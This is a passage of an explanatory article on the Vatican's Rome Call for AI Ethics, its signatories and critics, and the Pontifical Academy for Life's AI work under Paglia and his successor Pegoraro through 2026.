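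Benanti applied the idea to AI with the word "algorethics". At the 2020 press conference, he argued that human beings choose between good and evil, while a machine chooses on the basis of numbers. If machines are to make decisions about people, someone has to express ethical values as numbers so that the machine can compute judgements of good and bad. Benanti saw that this would be difficult. The most effective algorithms were also the least understood, and he called it an illusion to think that turning a problem into an equation solves it.

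The word soon took on weaker meanings. The Rome Call uses "algor-ethics" to mean the ethical use of AI according to six principles, and recommends considering ethics from the start of each algorithm's development. Francis used the term on the day of the signing, as Arocho Esteves reported in *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says* (2020), and by 2023 he explained it simply as ethical reflection on the use of algorithms. Benanti had asked for a technical method, and neither the Call nor the pope supplied one. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on systems that recommend content to users, still describes turning the Call's principles into concrete design methods as a significant challenge.

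### The text and its first signatories

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short document with chapters on ethics, education and rights. It takes its idea of human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and contains no specifically Catholic doctrine. Its six principles are:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** they must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit.
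- **Responsibility:** those who design and use AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** they must not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** the systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** the systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

Other passages are more specific. The signatories say people must know when they are dealing with a machine. They support new regulation for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition, and they want lawmakers to consider a "duty of explanation" that would cover an algorithm's purpose and criteria. The text does not mention the danger of self-destruction, which Paglia had raised when he introduced the subject three days earlier.

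Paglia was the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The other signatories were Smith for Microsoft, Kelly for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the minister Paola Pisano for the Italian government, according to the organisers' press release, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended. Kahn (2020), in Fortune's *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, lists him as a signatory, but the organisers' list omits him and is probably right.

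Paglia described the Call as "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. He added that the Academy was not sponsoring anything or entering an exclusive partnership with any company. People of any religion or none could therefore sign, and the Academy did not have to answer for everything a signatory did. Benanti told Tews that the organisers had called it the "Rome Call" and not the "Vatican Call" to keep it non-denominational. He gave only practical reasons, such as easier access to the pope, for holding the ceremony just outside Vatican territory.

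In practice, the Call was closer to the Church. At the event, Paglia read out a speech by the pope, and Benanti later described the first signature as that of the Catholic Church. In 2025 Paglia said that the Holy See promoted the Call but that it belonged to its signatories.

### New signatories, 2020 to 2025

The pandemic shut down public life in Italy days after the signing, and the Call made slow progress for almost three years. The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican foundation that promotes it, then organised a meeting on 10 January 2023 at which Jewish and Muslim delegations, led by Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, joined the Call. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), Francis gave an example of what the principles should prevent, saying that an algorithm must not decide the future of an asylum seeker.

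A month later Paglia announced that other religions would sign in Hiroshima. The first atomic bomb used in war had fallen there, so the place suited his comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The meeting took place on 9 and 10 July 2024, and its participants included Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís, as Chicago Catholic reported in *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024). The organisers counted eleven religions and sixteen new signatories, but Benanti later spoke of 21 religions.

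Universities and churches also joined the Call, including the Church of England. The Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame held a summit for universities, and Paglia said in 2025 that 200 Latin American universities had signed. By August 2024 the Call had more than 50 supporting organisations, according to *Papal adviser, head of Microsoft talk ethics and AI* (McClenahan, 2024).

Few large technology companies followed Microsoft and IBM. Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, signed at the Vatican on 24 April 2024. Apple, Amazon and Google had not taken part by January 2023, and in 2025 Paglia was still hoping to persuade Google and OpenAI. The Chinese company Huawei asked to join, but Paglia told The Washington Post that he and his colleagues had refused because they did not really know what its leaders thought.

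The refusal is hard to reconcile with Paglia's description of the Call as an open movement. If signing were only a promise, Huawei could have signed, and the public could have judged whether it kept its word. By turning Huawei away, the organisers implied that they trusted the companies they admitted. Paglia cited no published test that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had passed and Huawei had failed.

### Has the Call changed what companies do?

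This strengthens the objection Paglia's own staff had raised in 2019, that Microsoft wanted moral approval. Elias Wachtel, a writer quoted in Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*, similarly says that Silicon Valley's talks with the Vatican can help technology leaders repair a poor reputation, and that meetings with Francis gave them useful photographs.

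Kahn was sceptical on the day of the signing because the principles were vague and nobody could enforce them. The Call did not specify whether an algorithm had to be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affected. The current version on the campaign's website, Rome Call's *The Call*, resolves this by requiring systems to be "understandable to all", an even harder standard for complex AI to meet. Kahn also noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would check what customers ran on its cloud services. Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon contract, which could include AI for warfare.

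By 2019, a year before the Rome Call, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of them modelled on medical ethics. That year, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles work in medicine because doctors have a duty to their patients, a long professional tradition, tested ways of applying the principles and legal bodies that can punish misconduct. He wrote that AI developers lack all of these. The Rome Call did not supply them either, since its text provides for no reports, inspections or penalties.

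Roger Strand of the University of Bergen expressed similar doubts when he spoke at the Academy's 2023 assembly. He said that ethics guidelines and committees struggle with new technologies because economic growth, politics and market forces drive the technologies' development. His remarks are in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023).

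Microsoft has given two examples of the Rome principles' influence. Smith told The Washington Post that the company had developed a tool that could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of sound, and had chosen not to release it. He said the principles were part of what had helped Microsoft take a broad view of AI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the principle of inclusion had influenced the creation of a fellowship for researchers and civil society leaders, most of them from poorer countries. The fellows have helped Microsoft test AI models in several languages.

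The voice tool is weak evidence of the Call's influence, because Microsoft had good legal and commercial reasons to hold back a tool that could so obviously aid fraud, and Smith did not claim that the Call had decided the matter. The fellowship is a better example because Crampton linked it to a particular principle and it has produced identifiable work. But both statements come from company executives, and neither shows what Microsoft would have done without the Call. When GeekWire asked Smith in January 2023 whether the company's teams applied the principles in their decisions, he said yes, but then described Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard, adopted the year before. The Call may have influenced that standard, though Smith did not say so.

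The Call supports regulation, so it would be unfair to treat it as a substitute for law. Smith told GeekWire that AI needed both law and self-regulation, and Francis called in 2023 for a binding international treaty. Paglia wanted common rules too, but he thought companies had to help write them. In his interview with Allaire, he criticised Europe for making its rules without directly involving the large technology firms, and said such rules had little value.

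## Who succeeded Paglia in 2025, and what has happened to the Academy's AI work?

Paglia criticised Europe's AI rules in February 2025, about two months before he reached retirement age. Renzo Pegoraro, his deputy for almost nine years, took over the Academy that May and kept AI among its main subjects. The new pope, Leo XIV, has also made AI a theme of his pontificate, and the Academy now shares the subject with larger Vatican offices.

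### The handover

Church law requires bishops to offer their resignation at 75. Paglia reached that age in April 2020, less than two months after he signed the Rome Call. Wooden (2025) reports in *Pope names priest with medical degree president of Pontifical Academy for Life* that Francis asked him to stay until he was 80. Most of the Call's growth, including the meetings with other religions in 2023 and 2024, came in those five extra years.

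Paglia turned eighty on 21 April 2025, the day Francis died. Leo XIV, elected on 8 May, named Cardinal Baldassare Reina Grand Chancellor of the John Paul II Institute on 19 May and Pegoraro president of the Academy on 27 May.

Some of Paglia's opponents wondered whether Leo had pushed him out. Paglia denied it in an interview in the Italian newspaper La Stampa, which Cathcon, a blog hostile to him, translated as *Interview with Archbishop Paglia*. He said that all positions in the Curia expire at 80 and that Francis's death had only delayed the notice. His explanation is convincing, because he would have had to leave under any pope. Leo did, however, give the two offices Paglia had held to different people.

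### Pegoraro's career and programme

Pegoraro, who was 65 when Leo appointed him, trained as a doctor before he became a priest. He graduated in medicine and surgery from the University of Padua in 1985, joined the clergy of the diocese of Padua in 1989 and took a degree in moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 1990, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025). He then specialised in bioethics, which he taught at the theological faculty for north-eastern Italy. He also served as secretary general of the Lanza Foundation, an ethics centre in Padua, and from 2000 taught nursing ethics at Bambino Gesù, the Vatican's children's hospital in Rome. From 2010 to 2013 he was president of the European Association of Centres of Medical Ethics.

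He became Chancellor of the Academy on 1 September 2011, five years before Paglia arrived, so he also worked under Paglia's predecessor, Ignacio Carrasco de Paula. Crux reported that he had got on well with both men despite their different approaches. Colleagues in secular bioethics respected him partly because he did not emphasize being a priest.

Most observers regarded the appointment as routine, since popes often promote the second-in-command. According to Crux, Francis had probably arranged it before his death. If so, the appointment is little evidence of what Leo wanted. After the disputes of Paglia's years, some members of the Academy hoped for a return to the more conservative line of Cardinal Elio Sgreccia, president from 2005 to 2008.

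In his first statement, Pegoraro gave the Academy's critics little encouragement, promising to continue with the themes and methods of recent years. He listed global bioethics, dialogue with the sciences, AI and biotechnology, and respect for human life at every stage. He also praised the Academy's "international and interreligious" membership, one of the things the critics most disliked.

Pegoraro gave more detail that July in written answers to Catholic News Service, published as *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. His instructions were to continue the dialogue with experts from different fields, without forgetting the beginning and end of life. Asked how he would reassure Catholics who wanted only members who agreed with Church teaching, he replied that the Academy had been a place of study and discussion from the start. This is true but does not answer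 the objection, because until 2016 members had also promised to defend Church teaching on life.

He was more guarded than Paglia on the most contested subjects, though his answers point to the same policy. Asked whether the Academy would follow up its book on the theological ethics of life, he said only that its members were still reflecting. He mentioned the assisted suicide bill before the Italian parliament without taking a position on it, and spoke instead about palliative care. On food and water for patients in a vegetative state, he said that doctors, patients and families had to judge each case, which agrees with the Academy's 2024 booklet.

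### The Academy's work on AI since May 2025

The same interviewer asked Pegoraro to name the most urgent problem in bioethics and the biggest one in AI, and he answered both with the control of data. He argued that the wealth of the largest companies consists of information people put online themselves, and that this information can be used through technology for control and manipulation. He thought the efforts of the European Union and the United Nations were not enough and called for a worldwide coalition to protect data.

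This concern is narrower than Paglia's comparison between new technologies and nuclear weapons, and easier to turn into law. It is also awkward for the Rome Call, because the news agency's editors took his reference to big companies to include Microsoft, one of the Call's first signatories.

Pegoraro also became president of the RenAIssance Foundation. Paolo Benanti is its scientific director, and Andrea Ciucci, a priest, is secretary general of both the foundation and the Academy. Notices from the Vatican and the Rome Call website record the following activities:

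| Date | Activity | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | New signatory of the Rome Call | Qualcomm, a chip company |
| 27 October 2025 | New signatory of the Rome Call | Salesforce, a business software company |
| 10–12 November 2025 | Congress on AI and medicine | International federation of Catholic doctors |
| 14 March 2026 | Agreement on peace and AI ethics | UN University for Peace |
| 25 May 2026 | Conference on AI, work and demographic change | Deloitte Central Mediterranean, a consulting firm |
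| 30 October 2026 | Meeting with AI scientists | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI |
| 16 November 2026 | Agreement on AI ethics and interreligious dialogue | Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace |

Pegoraro's comments on the Salesforce signing show how he understands the Call. He said that stating abstract principles was not enough, and that a company like Salesforce could build ethics into AI from the design stage, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Like Benanti, he calls this algorethics. But the announcement named no design method that Salesforce would adopt and no way for outsiders to check its progress, so the doubts about the earlier signatories apply to Salesforce too.

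The November 2025 congress, subtitled "The Challenge of Human Dignity", was closer to the Academy's original work. Pegoraro said it would build on the Rome Call by examining what AI changes in medicine. Leo sent the participants his good wishes in the *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025). The Holy See Press Office's announcement (2025) quoted an earlier statement in which Leo credited generative AI with helping health research but worried about its effect on people's ability to grasp reality.

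The Academy's next general assembly, in February 2026, was about how to provide healthcare for everyone, not about AI. Members discussed examples from five continents. Leo XIV received them on 16 February, in his first meeting with the Academy. He spoke about unequal life expectancy, attacks on hospitals in war, and the links between human health and the environment, but did not mention AI. He also told the members that they did well to keep working on global bioethics.

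That sentence is more relevant to the dispute over Paglia's reforms than to AI. Paglia's critics accused him of diluting the defence of life by extending it to social and environmental questions. Leo approved of extending it, but he did not comment on contraception or assisted suicide, where the disagreement was sharpest.

### *Magnifica humanitas* and the Vatican's AI commission

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. In his July 2025 interview, Pegoraro said the Academy could make an important contribution to papal teaching on such subjects, but he did not say that Leo had asked the Academy for a draft.

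The Academy had no speaker at the presentation in the Vatican's Synod Hall. Two cardinals presented the text: Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, and Michael Czerny, head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with social questions. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, moderated. Two theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke, according to *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), from Czerny's dicastery.

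This does not mean that Leo ignored the Academy, since it is an advisory body and the encyclical belongs to the Church's social teaching, which is mainly Czerny's field. But at the presentation, the Academy received no public credit for its earlier work. Parolin (2026), in *Discorso di apertura*, said that the Church of the 1890s could not always talk directly to the industrialists who were changing society, whereas today it is already in dialogue with companies, governments and universities. The Rome Call is one of the clearest examples of that dialogue, but Parolin mentioned neither the Call nor the Academy.

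Pegoraro himself connected the encyclical to the Rome Call that afternoon, while opening the Academy's conference with Deloitte at the Lateran Palace. Qu Dongyu of the FAO, one of the Call's first signatories, also spoke there. Pegoraro said that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). He welcomed the encyclical's concern that technology is never neutral once it shapes work, care and collective decisions. The two documents share this concern, but that does not show that one influenced the other.

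The Vatican had also reorganised its work on AI that month. On 16 May it announced an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence with members from seven bodies. Four are the dicasteries for doctrine, for culture and education, for communication, and for human development. The other three are the Academy and the pontifical academies for the natural and the social sciences. Czerny's dicastery coordinates the commission for its first year, as it explained in *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The members share information on their projects, consult experts and help local churches. They also work on the use of AI inside the Holy See and may write guidelines for it. At their first meeting, on 17 June, the participants recalled the Rome Call as part of the Church's path so far, according to the dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).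 The Academy has kept its own projects and partners, but it no longer has the prominence it had in 2020.

### The October 2026 meeting

In its most notable AI event under Pegoraro, the Academy brought AI scientists to the Vatican with the Future of Life Institute on 30 October 2026. The guests included the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell said the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and admitted "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeeded. He wanted them to turn to systems guaranteed to stay under human control. Tegmark hoped the Vatican's moral leadership would help change the developers' direction, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

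Russell warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than they are, a specific reason for concern that Paglia's 2020 warning had lacked. The Academy had written the Rome Call with companies that develop and sell AI, but this time it chose partners, Russell and Tegmark, who think the leading companies are on the wrong course. Pegoraro did not take sides. He said the meeting was valuable because it brought different points of view together.

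Leo received the participants the same day. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that people remain free to guide, change or reject uses of AI. He added that a reliable system is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose effects nobody can properly foresee or control, which is close to Russell's concern. He opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality, because victims of harm might then confront a faceless entity instead of a responsible human being. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

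Leo's last point bears most directly on the Academy. He said that many of the right principles are already known and that the world now needs "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He asked for common standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people accountable. The Rome Call provides principles but none of these mechanisms, which its critics had found missing. Leo did not present his request as a criticism of the Call.

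### Pegoraro's consecration and Paglia's later statements

Leo made Pegoraro a titular archbishop on 25 March 2026, giving him the same rank as his predecessor. Parolin consecrated him on 21 June at a Catholic care institution in Sarmeola di Rubano, near Padua. Pegoraro had volunteered there as a doctor while in the seminary and now chairs its ethics committee, according to Padovanews' *Mons. Renzo Pegoraro è arcivescovo* (2026). Paglia was one of the two bishops who assisted Parolin. His interview about the reforms had appeared only a month earlier, so his role suggests that the new controversy had not damaged his relations with Pegoraro.

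When he left office in May 2025, Paglia told La Stampa that he would keep working on technology as far as he could. He asked whether its benefits would reach many people or only a few, and whether more sophisticated weapons would make it easier for humanity to eliminate itself.

By the following spring Paglia was more concerned with death. His book *La vita e l'attesa* ("Life and Waiting") deals with old age, resurrection and eternal life. He discussed it with Galeazzi in *Sento l’urgenza di un nuovo umanesimo contro Thiel e Musk* (La Stampa, 24 April 2026), where he objected to the idea that technology can provide a kind of immortality on earth. He quoted Elon Musk's view that ageing is like a program that the right biological tools could change, and said that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of the software company Palantir, rebels against the belief that everyone must die. He also cited Mark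 Zuckerberg's promise of $3 billion for research to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century.

The last example does not fit well, because a hospital or a Catholic medical charity could share the aim of curing disease without wanting to abolish death. Paglia's main objection was that science and technology are growing stronger while politics, ethics and law are becoming less able to set rules for them. He did not want to stop technological development, but he thought limits on research were not enough. He called on believers and non-believers to work out an ethical response together, and repeated his 2020 formula about humanising technology. He did not propose a particular law or institution.
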